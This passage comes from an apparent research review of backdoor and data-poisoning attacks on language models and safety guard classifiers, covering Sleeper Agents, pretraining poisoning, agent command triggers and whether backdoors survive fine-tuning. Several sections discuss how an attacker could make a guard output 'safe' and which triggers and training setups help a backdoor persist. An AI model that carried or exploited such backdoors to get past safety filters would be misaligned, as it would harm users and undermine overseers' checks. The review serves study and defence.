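In practice, fine-tuning also changes the layers that produce the summary vector, so triggered texts produce vectors close to v rather than exactly v. The label stays the same unless the change moves those vectors across the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe".

An attacker can overcome the uncertainty by planting several triggers with different vectors. A second trigger could lead to −v, or (−1, −1, −1). Guard A scores this −0.80 and guard B scores it 0.50, so each guard now has one trigger that produces "safe". Using opposite vectors works whenever w · v is larger in magnitude than b. The attacker still has to find out which trigger produces "safe", but a few test messages to the finished system would be enough.

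Shen and colleagues measured how many of a task's labels a set of triggers could make the classifier output. They planted eight triggers whose vectors were different combinations of blocks of 1 and −1, fine-tuned the model, and repeated the process ten times. On a news dataset with four topics, the triggers reached 95% of the labels on average. On a YouTube dataset with nine classes, they reached 67.8%, which rose to 82% with sixteen triggers. A guard that only separates safe from unsafe has two labels, and one that also assigns harm categories has many more, but an attacker who wants to evade either guard only needs a trigger that makes it output "safe".

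Shen and colleagues also measured the minimum number of copies of a trigger needed to change a text's label. After fine-tuning on about 8,000 examples, their attack needed an average of 1.00, 1.14 and 1.54 copies on three datasets of abusive posts and comments. Kurita and colleagues' older method, which Shen and colleagues had prepared for film reviews, needed between 1.95 and 6.27 copies on the same datasets. Preparing the older attack for the wrong task made it weaker but did not disable it. Spam was again the most resistant, with the newer attack needing five or six copies. These averages combine toxic posts that became "not toxic" with harmless posts that became "toxic", and only the former would help someone evade a filter.

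### Scrambling the meaning instead of fixing it

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) also attacked BERT without knowing the task, but they did not choose a vector. BERT is pretrained to predict missing words. The researchers continued this training on sentences containing a trigger, but replaced the correct answer with a random word. The model therefore learned to misrepresent any sentence containing the trigger.

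They fine-tuned the poisoned model for ten tasks and measured how far performance fell when they inserted triggers. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% for a clean model to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers, fell from 83.9% to 33.0%. On text without triggers, the poisoned models mostly performed within about 1% of the clean ones.

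One result suggests that scrambling can have much the same effect as a fixed vector. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy dropped to 31.6% and the F1 score for "same meaning" dropped to zero. The classifier therefore recognised no matching pairs, as would happen if it called every triggered pair different.

The backdoor had almost no effect on the finished classifiers when Chen and colleagues used a word's antonym, instead of a random word, as the wrong answer in the poisoned training. They suggest that opposites appear in similar sentences, so the model represents them similarly and the poisoned training changes little.

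Scrambling is less useful than a fixed vector to an attacker trying to evade a guard, because it makes the guard unreliable on triggered text but doesn't let the attacker steer it towards "safe". If the guard classified triggered text as "unsafe", the trigger would only get the attacker's messages blocked.

A classifier can also give almost every input containing the trigger the same label without the attacker intending it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted a backdoor that made "Trump" a trigger for positive or negative sentiment, then built classifiers for unrelated tasks on the same model. One sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. It labelled 6.09% of ordinary entries "animal", but 99.88% of entries in which the trigger had replaced the first word. The paper reports similar patterns in BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5.

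The labels in these accidental cases were only partly predictable. A backdoor for positive sentiment made a grammar classifier label most triggered sentences acceptable, and one for negative sentiment made it label most of them unacceptable. But a gender classifier mostly labeled them "female" in both cases. An attacker therefore could not safely assume that a backdoor for positive sentiment would make a guard label triggered text "safe".

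Zhang and colleagues trained only the new head and left the poisoned model frozen, so training did not change the weights that contained the backdoor. Their results apply most closely to guards that use another model's unchanged internal states, like the small classifier of Mohammad and Bayazıt, and less to guards such as Llama Guard, whose developers retrained the whole model.

### Choosing the label in advance

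An attacker who knows what the target class looks like can avoid the uncertainty about labels. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed this in image models with an attack called TransTroj, which makes the internal vector of a triggered image resemble that of a real member of the target class, such as a sunflower. Any classifier that learns to recognise sunflowers should then label the triggered image "sunflower".

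The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker downloads about ten photographs of sunflowers and averages the vectors that a clean model produces for them. The trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker optimises this pattern until the clean model's vectors for patterned images are close to the sunflower average. In the second stage, the attacker trains the model itself to bring the vectors for patterned images even closer to that average, while keeping its vectors for ordinary images almost unchanged.

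Clean fine-tuning may even help this backdoor last. The developer's data contains real sunflowers, so each training step that teaches the classifier to recognise them also reinforces the label the attacker needs. Fine-tuning does not reinforce the label in this way if the backdoor uses an arbitrary vector like (1, 1, 1).

Wang and colleagues tested four models on tasks involving everyday objects, traffic signs and pet breeds. They fine-tuned every weight for 20 passes through the data. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates after fine-tuning.

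| Model | Tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 98.7–100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 91.5–100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6 | 99.4–100% |
| CLIP (image part) | 3 | 98.9–100% |

NeuBA, an older attack with fixed vectors, had success rates between 2.9% and 82.0% on the first three models. Most of the advantage came from the optimised pattern. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary patch and kept the rest of the method, the success rates on three tasks with sunflowers as the target fell to 68.8%, 10.9% and 6.3%.

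The target class must exist in the developer's task. This would seriously limit an attacker who knew nothing about that task, but every guard has a class for harmless text, and examples of it are easy to find. The trigger is a harder problem, because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, whereas a chatbot user can type only whole characters. The closest method to TransTroj for text is that of Kurita and colleagues, who replaced the trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words from the target class. Wang and colleagues did not test text, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an equivalent attack on a guard would work.

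### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a network more than others. A network like BERT processes text through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version. The lower layers capture general features of language, which nearly every task needs, while the upper layers capture more of what is specific to a task. A developer who turns BERT into a classifier has little reason to change the lower layers much, so a backdoor there is more likely to last.

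In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), Li, Song and colleagues looked for this pattern in poisoned models by comparing each layer's internal state for a text containing a trigger with its state for the same text containing a harmless unfamiliar token instead. In a model with a version of Kurita and colleagues' backdoor, the lower layers' states were nearly the same for both texts. The backdoor was in the upper layers, where fine-tuning does the most to erase it.

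Li and colleagues then designed an attack that also plants the backdoor in the lower layers. During the poisoned training, they attached the same simple classifier to every layer and trained each layer to produce the attacker's label when the trigger was present. After clean fine-tuning, the lower layers still reacted strongly to the trigger, and only the top few had begun to lose the backdoor.

The attack was tested with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, five times Kurita and colleagues' usual setting. On film reviews, the trigger changed 56.5% of labels, compared with 18.0% for Kurita and colleagues' gradient method, 12.0% for simple poisoning and 8.9% for a clean base model. The comparison omitted the step in Kurita and colleagues' method that replaces the triggers' rows in the input table, so it does not show how well their full method would have done.

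The deeper backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 89.5%, from 92.5% for the clean model, a difference that a careful developer might notice. The attack also failed in some cases. When Li and colleagues prepared it on one email dataset and the developer fine-tuned on another, a single trigger word changed the classification of only 2.4% of the spam. With the two datasets swapped, it changed 79.2%. Li and colleagues did not test toxicity detection.

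Shen and colleagues found further reasons why the backdoor in their own attack survived. When they replaced the poisoned BERT's input table with a clean one's, the backdoor still worked, so it was in the layers above. The trigger therefore did not have to be a rare token whose row fine-tuning would not change. Even "the", which occurred about 40,000 times in the clean fine-tuning data, worked as a trigger with an average of 1.72 copies added to the text.

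Words that mattered to the task made much worse triggers. When the developer trained a product-review classifier, "bad" needed 14.8 copies and "great" needed 8.4. Fine-tuning teaches the model what these words mean for the label, which overwrites what the attacker taught it. For the same reason, a word such as "bomb" would probably be a worse trigger in a guard than a word unrelated to safety.

The amount of clean data also affected whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned model on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. The backdoor changed little with the smaller datasets, most triggers weakened beyond 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data was less effective at removing the backdoor. Over 25 passes, most triggers weakened somewhat at first and then stayed about the same.

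### Do these attacks carry over to today's guards?

Today's guards differ from these classifiers in size, with between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters, and usually in how they output a classification. Most are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Attacks from the BERT period have also tended to be less effective on modern language models, so their success rates should not be applied directly to guards.

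The mathematics of the fixed vector does carry over. A guard like Llama Guard scores "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word, and each score is the product of the model's final internal vector h and that word's row in the output layer. The guard prefers "safe" when

(u_safe − u_unsafe) · h > 0

where u_safe and u_unsafe are the two rows. This is the same formula as in the example above, with w = u_safe − u_unsafe and b = 0. If a trigger forced h to the same value in every text, the guard would give every triggered text the same verdict.

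A guard of this kind might even be easier to steer than a BERT classifier. BERT's classifier head starts from random values, so the attacker cannot know w, but the rows for "safe" and "unsafe" are already in the base model. An attacker could therefore choose a vector that favours "safe" before publishing the base model. The attacker would have to guess which words the developer will use, since Granite Guardian, for example, answers "Yes" or "No". Fine-tuning would also have to leave the two rows roughly unchanged. None of the BERT experiments tested this.

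However, forcing h to a fixed value is probably harder in a decoder. Shen and colleagues knew which position a BERT classifier would use, because the marker is always at the start of the text. A decoder guard gives its verdict at the end of a long prompt, so the attacker would have to make the trigger affect that position without having seen the prompt's wording.

A long input can also make a trigger less effective. Li and colleagues prepared a backdoor on short film reviews and tested it on reviews averaging 230 words. Inserting one trigger into a review changed 15.0% of labels, while inserting ten changed 55.7%. A guard's prompt is often longer than these reviews, though a larger model may be better at detecting a single word in a long text.

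Judging by the amount of fine-tuning data, a backdoor might survive in some guards but not others. Llama Guard and Aegis each had between 10,000 and 11,000 training examples, which is in the range where Shen and colleagues' backdoor remained strong. Qwen3Guard had over twice the amount that removed it. But those thresholds come from a much smaller model with its own learning rate and type of data, so they don't establish limits for a guard.

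Recent tests on larger models often change the task in a different way than a guard developer would. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), for example, sets out to poison a model on film reviews, fine-tune it on clean reviews, and then train it to write code and solve maths problems. A guard developer does roughly the reverse, turning a general-purpose text generator into a classifier.

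*MetaBackdoor* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its backdoor makes a language model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. The researchers planted the backdoor using a dataset of programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean data to sort news articles by topic. When the input reached that length, the fine-tuned model still revealed the prompt about 40% of the time instead of naming a topic. Its accuracy on ordinary articles was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

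A backdoor in a decoder can survive training as a classifier, at least in part, without a visible loss of accuracy. But this payload replaced the label with other text. The software around a guard could block any message that gets an answer other than "safe" or "unsafe", so a backdoor of this kind would not necessarily let anything harmful through.

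## Do backdoors survive the later training of large language models?

After pretraining, developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a test, such as whether a program runs, or from a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer.

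A backdoor from pretraining has to survive these stages to reach any guard that a developer builds on the finished chatbot, as NVIDIA did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yet developers don't aim any of this training at a backdoor they haven't noticed. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data minimises

L(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ, x) over training examples x, none of which contains the trigger

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ measures the error on one example. A benign model and a backdoored model that respond identically to untriggered inputs have exactly the same L, so the training gives no direct advantage to the benign one. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect, when a change that improves the responses to clean inputs also disturbs the weights behind the triggered response. DPO on clean pairs has the same limitation. So does reinforcement learning, because a low score can discourage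 the payload only if the model produces it during training.

### Backdoors added after pretraining

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned language models on large amounts of malicious data, then tried to remove the resulting behaviour with safety training. One backdoor made a model write code with security vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), this backdoor survived reinforcement learning with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

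Some of the backdoors also persisted through supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one of the findings as a warning about this method, which may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. This could happen because testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find inputs that only resemble it. A model that stops reacting to those inputs, but still reacts to the real trigger, meets the training objective and looks safer in the next round of tests.

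Hubinger and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about poisoned pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the attack took place entirely after pretraining and needed a lot of malicious data. An outsider who can only publish web pages does not have access to that later training.

The result also seems to depend on details of the setup. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, another group of researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a backdoor that made the models repeat a hostile phrase. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant it (the algorithm that updates the weights), and whether the researchers planted it by chain-of-thought distillation. This method trains a model on the answers of another model that reasons in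 writing first. Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made a backdoor more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make the backdoor less robust. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it is weak evidence of how often that will happen.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues put their poison in the pretraining data, where an outside attacker would have to put it. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from an open corpus. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. They then gave each model clean supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using a dataset of helpful conversations and, for safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

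The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant's reply contained the payload. An attacker can't know which markers a developer will use to separate the turns of a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the chats in five existing models' formats, none of which was the format they later used in post-training.

They tested four attacks in separate models:

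| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Replies with gibberish | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats the prompt, which may be confidential | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | No consistent difference from clean models |
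| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false fact | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, and three of the four attacks met that standard. One of those three, belief manipulation, is not a backdoor because it has no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the topic, so two of the three backdoors persisted.

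The gibberish backdoor was also hard to notice, because without the trigger the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones did. Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison in steps and found that this backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001% of the training data. That is about one million tokens, a little over twice the amount in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor.

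These models were small and were trained on about 5% of the text used in a full training run for their architecture. Zhang and colleagues caution that longer training might change the results.

### Why the jailbreak did not last

Of the four attacks, the jailbreak is the most similar to disabling a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues built its poisoned chats from harmful requests in HH-RLHF, each followed by the trigger and an unsafe answer. After post-training, they added the trigger to a separate set of harmful requests and used Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. By this measure, the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones.

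When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which Llama Guard 2 would be unlikely to label unsafe. The models still had some association between the trigger and abnormal behaviour, but they didn't give the attacker a usable answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor. Their choice of data may have made this easier. The attacker's harmful requests came from the same dataset as the safety training, so the developer's examples taught the models to respond safely to requests much like the poisoned ones. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same post-training also taught the models to answer every kind of request coherently, yet the gibberish backdoor survived it.

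The payloads also differ in difficulty. Any random text counts as gibberish, but a successful jailbreak requires a coherent and relevant answer to a dangerous question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern from so little pretraining. If so, a stronger model might retain a jailbreak that these models did not. The researchers could not reliably measure most of the attacks before post-training, because a base model does not yet behave like a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the models lost the jailbreak or never properly learned it.

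The order of training could also matter. A base model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so it may well answer them with or without a trigger. The trigger then does little to help the model predict text during pretraining, and the model is unlikely to learn to connect it with compliance. In Souly and colleagues' successful jailbreak backdoor, the fine-tuning data paired the trigger with compliance and its absence with refusal, so the trigger did help predict the response. Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not test this explanation, but if it is right, the stage at which an attacker plants a jailbreak matters as much as the amount of poison.

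### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor made an AI agent run an attacker's command, put their models through more stages of clean training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then fine-tuned them on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe responses. They next used DPO on 9,369 pairs of safety responses, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

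To test the agents, the researchers wrote about 1,000 prompts for each type of trigger and sampled 32 responses to each prompt. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the attacker's command. They argue that this suits a deployed agent because it may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contained the command, which gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

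The table shows both measures after all the clean training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The ordinary string belongs to a family of strings that can occur naturally in a user's request, while an attacker has to plant the rare string in something the agent reads.

| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
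|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |

The two measures can differ greatly. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, then

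Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

and a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give a Pass@32 of about 44%. The 4B model with the rare string reached only 10.5%, so its successes were concentrated in a few prompts. On the prompts where it succeeded at all, it did so in about one attempt in six. For a guard, which normally judges each message once, the single-attempt rate is the closer comparison, though an attacker could send a message again.

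The poison caused the behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained clean models in the same way, and these did not issue the command on any prompt. The poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent, and they performed about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks.

It is less clear that the ordinary string was itself the better trigger. The researchers tested it in requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a plausible reply. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and excluded requests that involved downloading or installing. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the prompts. The ordinary string did generalise well, since variants of it that were absent from the poisoned data worked almost exactly as often as those the model had seen.

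The effect of model size is also uncertain. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. The larger models' higher success rates might be partly due to having fewer tokens per parameter. In single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and a corpus scaled to each model, Pass@32 for the rare string was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. With 250 documents, none of five runs produced the command, whichever trigger the researchers used.

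The backdoor often failed to appear before clean supervised fine-tuning, when the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. In one of the three 4B runs with the ordinary string, Pass@32 was 1.3% before this training. After it, Pass@32 was at least 83.8% in every run. Training the models to follow instructions had made the backdoor usable, so a test of the base model alone could have missed it.

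DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little. This is weaker evidence of the backdoor's strength than it might seem, because DPO made only about 220 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. By the estimate used earlier for Llama Guard, those updates could change a weight by at most about 0.0002.

### Stated rules and demonstrated behaviour

The results in the table come from poisoned documents that stated a rule linking the trigger to the command, in prose written like technical documentation. Hu and colleagues call these documents declarations. They also tried demonstrations like Zhang and colleagues' imitation chats, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command.

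Demonstrations taught the backdoor much less well than declarations did, even though they resemble the situation in which it has to work. In the 4B model, Pass@32 after all the clean training was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations with the ordinary string, and 0.0% and 10.5% with the rare string.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of document teach the model different things. Demonstrations teach it a way of responding in a conversation, which the many thousands of clean conversations in supervised fine-tuning can replace. Declarations teach it something more like a fact about what the trigger calls for. Clean fine-tuning shows the model how to use a terminal but never contradicts this false fact, so the model can still apply it when choosing a command. The fact is also not tied to any conversation format, whereas the demonstrations used formats that the finished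 agent never encountered.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the extra variety may have helped the declarations. The demonstrations also had almost no effect in the base model before fine-tuning, so they may have failed to plant a general backdoor, leaving clean training little to remove.

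If Hu and colleagues are right, Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated how well a jailbreak can persist, because they taught it only through demonstrations. A jailbreak taught as a stated rule about harmful requests might persist better, although safety training would oppose it more directly than terminal training opposed the attacker's command.

### Backdoors that failed in newer models

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated a range of published attacks on newer models, mainly Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). Several attacks worked far less well than their original papers had reported. However, the researchers did not study poisoned pretraining data, and many of the failures happened while they were planting the backdoor.

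One such attack, BadEdit, changes a few weights directly so that a trigger word leads to a chosen label. It worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, but across three newer models and two classification tasks, its success rate was 40.0%, 20.7% and 10.9% in three cases and below 2% in the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that the later layers of a deep network dilute an edit to two layers. But the models were also poor classifiers. On a news task with four topics, the two Llama models labelled 28.7% and 32.3% of ordinary texts correctly, barely better than guessing. The success rate counts only texts that the model first classified correctly, so some of these success rates may be based on very few texts.

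Another attack was designed to carry a backdoor from one language to others. It had worked more than 90% of the time in larger models, but in Li and colleagues' tests it failed in all 24 combinations of model, method and language. In at least one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, there was little to carry over, because the backdoor worked at most 1.0% of the time even in English. A backdoor for agents also failed in Qwen3-4B when 31 of the 187 training examples were poisoned, although it reached a 90% success rate in the smallest Llama model.

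Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a jailbreak backdoor survives later training. They fine-tuned five models on 440 examples, 20 of which contained a trigger. They then tried to restore safe behaviour by training each model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The table shows what percentage of 50 harmful test requests each model did not refuse.

| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
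|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 86 | 78 | 70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The safety training nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but not from the other models. The small increases in the other models mean little, because each request accounts for two percentage points. The result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues used the same attack on that model in two later experiments, the attack succeeded only 4% and 8% of the time before they applied any defence. The model may have been hard to backdoor reliably, which would also make the backdoor easier to remove.

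Li and colleagues also tested models that were poisoned before the developer trained them. They took published copies of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, that contained fixed-vector backdoors, including the one by Shen and colleagues described earlier. They then trained these copies as sentiment and news classifiers with LoRA or with adapters (small layers inserted into a network). Without a defence, the triggers still worked between 99.7% and 100% of the time. LoRA and adapters both leave the original weights frozen, so the developer's training did not overwrite the backdoors.

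### Later training that did remove a backdoor

Stronger evidence of removal comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which tests Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. The researchers planted a jailbreak backdoor during supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%, so the backdoor was effective before clean training began. After clean DPO with safety data from HH-RLHF, the results with and without the trigger overlapped, and the researchers concluded that DPO had deactivated the backdoor.

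Clean fine-tuning also removed simple backdoors in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their success rate fell to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in Llama-3.2-1B. The low rates were again partly due to a failure to plant the backdoor, because the simple method worked reliably only in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Backdoors planted with the paper's own method survived much better. This method selects trigger tokens for which the poisoned training and the clean task push the weights in similar directions, the same principle that Kurita and colleagues applied to BERT.

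*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes a third experiment, in which several participants trained a model together, each handling some of its layers. An attacker who controlled one group of layers planted a backdoor that succeeded 94% of the time. Safety training on the finished model reduced its success rate to about 60%.

### What could explain the disagreements

The table lists the main results. Some percentages are for success over 32 attempts and others are for a single response, so they are not directly comparable.

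| Study | What the attacker poisoned | Clean training afterwards | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning data, after pretraining | Supervised, reinforcement or adversarial safety training | Some backdoors, including one for insecure code |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Gibberish, prompt copying and biased beliefs, but no working jailbreak |
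| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Attacker's command in the 4B model: 92.7% with an ordinary string, 10.5% with a rare one (32 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues, jailbreak | 20 of 440 fine-tuning examples | 50 examples of refusal | Triggered compliance in four of five models |
| Li and colleagues, RoBERTa | Published encoder weights | LoRA or adapters for classification | 99.7–100% |
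| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 2% of refusal examples in fine-tuning | DPO with safety data | No visible effect of the trigger |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simple triggers | Fine-tuning data | Clean fine-tuning | 0% in one model, below 5% in another |
| *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* | Some layers, during post-training | Safety training | About 60% |

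The content of the clean data probably explains part of the pattern. Hu and colleagues and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* both used DPO with safety data from HH-RLHF, but only the second paper reports that this disabled the backdoor. Its payload was a harmful answer, which the safety data taught the model to avoid. Hu and colleagues' payload was a terminal command, which training on conversations about harmful topics would rarely discourage. If this explanation is right, safety training protects best against backdoors whose payloads resemble the harms it covers.

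The amount of clean training must matter too. Training on Li and colleagues' 50 refusals countered their jailbreak just as directly, but removed it from only one model. The success rate of Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean pretraining steps. If that pattern held, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would weaken a backdoor only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

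Frozen weights explain the RoBERTa result better than an unusually strong backdoor would, since Shen and colleagues' own backdoor stopped working after full fine-tuning on enough product reviews.

Differences in scoring could make similar behaviour look like survival in one study and removal in another. Zhang and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if a classifier labelled the answer unsafe, while Li and colleagues counted any answer without words of refusal as successful. A model that responds to the trigger with incoherent text would therefore tend to count as a failed jailbreak under Zhang and colleagues' method and a successful one under Li and colleagues'.

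Outcomes vary even when the method and scoring are the same. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that later fine-tuning erased some ordinary agent backdoors, weakened others and left the rest in place. Some of the variation is due to chance. Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7B model three times with the ordinary string, changing only the random seed, and Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Many of the other results, including those for low amounts of poison, come from a single run.

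## Would a backdoor survive the training that turns a base model into a guard?

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a base model, fine-tunes a guard from it on clean data, and then tests the trigger on the guard. In the closest work, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that someone who can alter a safety classifier's fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor in the classifier, sometimes without lowering its performance enough for testers to notice. They left poisoning the base model to future work.

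Until someone tests whether a backdoor survives guard training, the best guide is the research on chatbots and agents, adjusted for how that training differs.

### How guard training differs from chat training

| | Chat post-training | Guard training |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Free text | A verdict, sometimes with a harm category or written reasoning |
| Harmful requests | Some of the examples; the model learns to refuse | Central to the dataset; the model learns to label them "unsafe" |
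| Amount of data | Hu and colleagues: about 144,000 examples, then 9,369 preference pairs | Llama Guard: about 10,500 examples; Aegis: 11,000; Qwen3Guard: 1.19 million |
| Weights trained | Usually all | All, or only LoRA adapters |
| Pruning | Optional | Attractive, because a guard may run on every message |

Teaching a model to answer with one of two words should hinder a text payload, because the developer's examples all push the model to start its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", while a payload such as an insult starts with something else. The best evidence comes from the news classifier in *MetaBackdoor*. Training it to name a topic weakened the backdoor, but it still leaked its system prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. Even when a trigger no longer produces its text, it may disturb the model's internal state and so change the verdict, as it did in the encoder experiments. How often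 this would happen in a guard that generates text is unknown.

Training a model to label harmful examples as harmful should hinder a backdoor whose payload is compliance with harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used scores from a preference model, disabled the jailbreak backdoor, as clean DPO did. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak also failed after safety training. But clean examples contain no trigger, so they counteract the payload only indirectly. They might reinforce a backdoor that works like TransTroj, the attack on image models, though Wang and colleagues did not test TransTroj on text.

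The command backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent still worked after training on about 150,000 clean examples. Llama Guard and Aegis were each trained on fewer than a tenth as many, so that amount of training alone would probably not remove a backdoor that strong. Qwen3Guard was trained on about eight times as many examples as the agents, which should make a backdoor less likely to survive. It also started from instruction-tuned models, so a backdoor from pretraining would first have had to survive the chat training.

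LoRA should help a backdoor survive because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The main evidence is that the triggers in the poisoned RoBERTa encoders still worked at least 99.7% of the time after LoRA training. However, a model's behaviour can change even when its original weights do not. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, used LoRA to fine-tune three finished guards on 2,000 general instructions. The share of harmful prompts that Granite Guardian refused fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. None of the examples taught the guards to accept harmful requests, so the loss was a side effect, and a backdoor could disappear in the same way. The figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 test prompts and looked for words of refusal, which suits a chatbot better than a guard that answers "Yes" or "No".

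Pruning deletes weights, or larger parts of a network, that seem to contribute little. It could remove a backdoor if the parts that respond to the trigger are inactive on ordinary text. It would have less effect on a backdoor that relies on the same parts as ordinary language. This is only reasoning, since none of the experiments described so far pruned a poisoned model while turning it into a guard.

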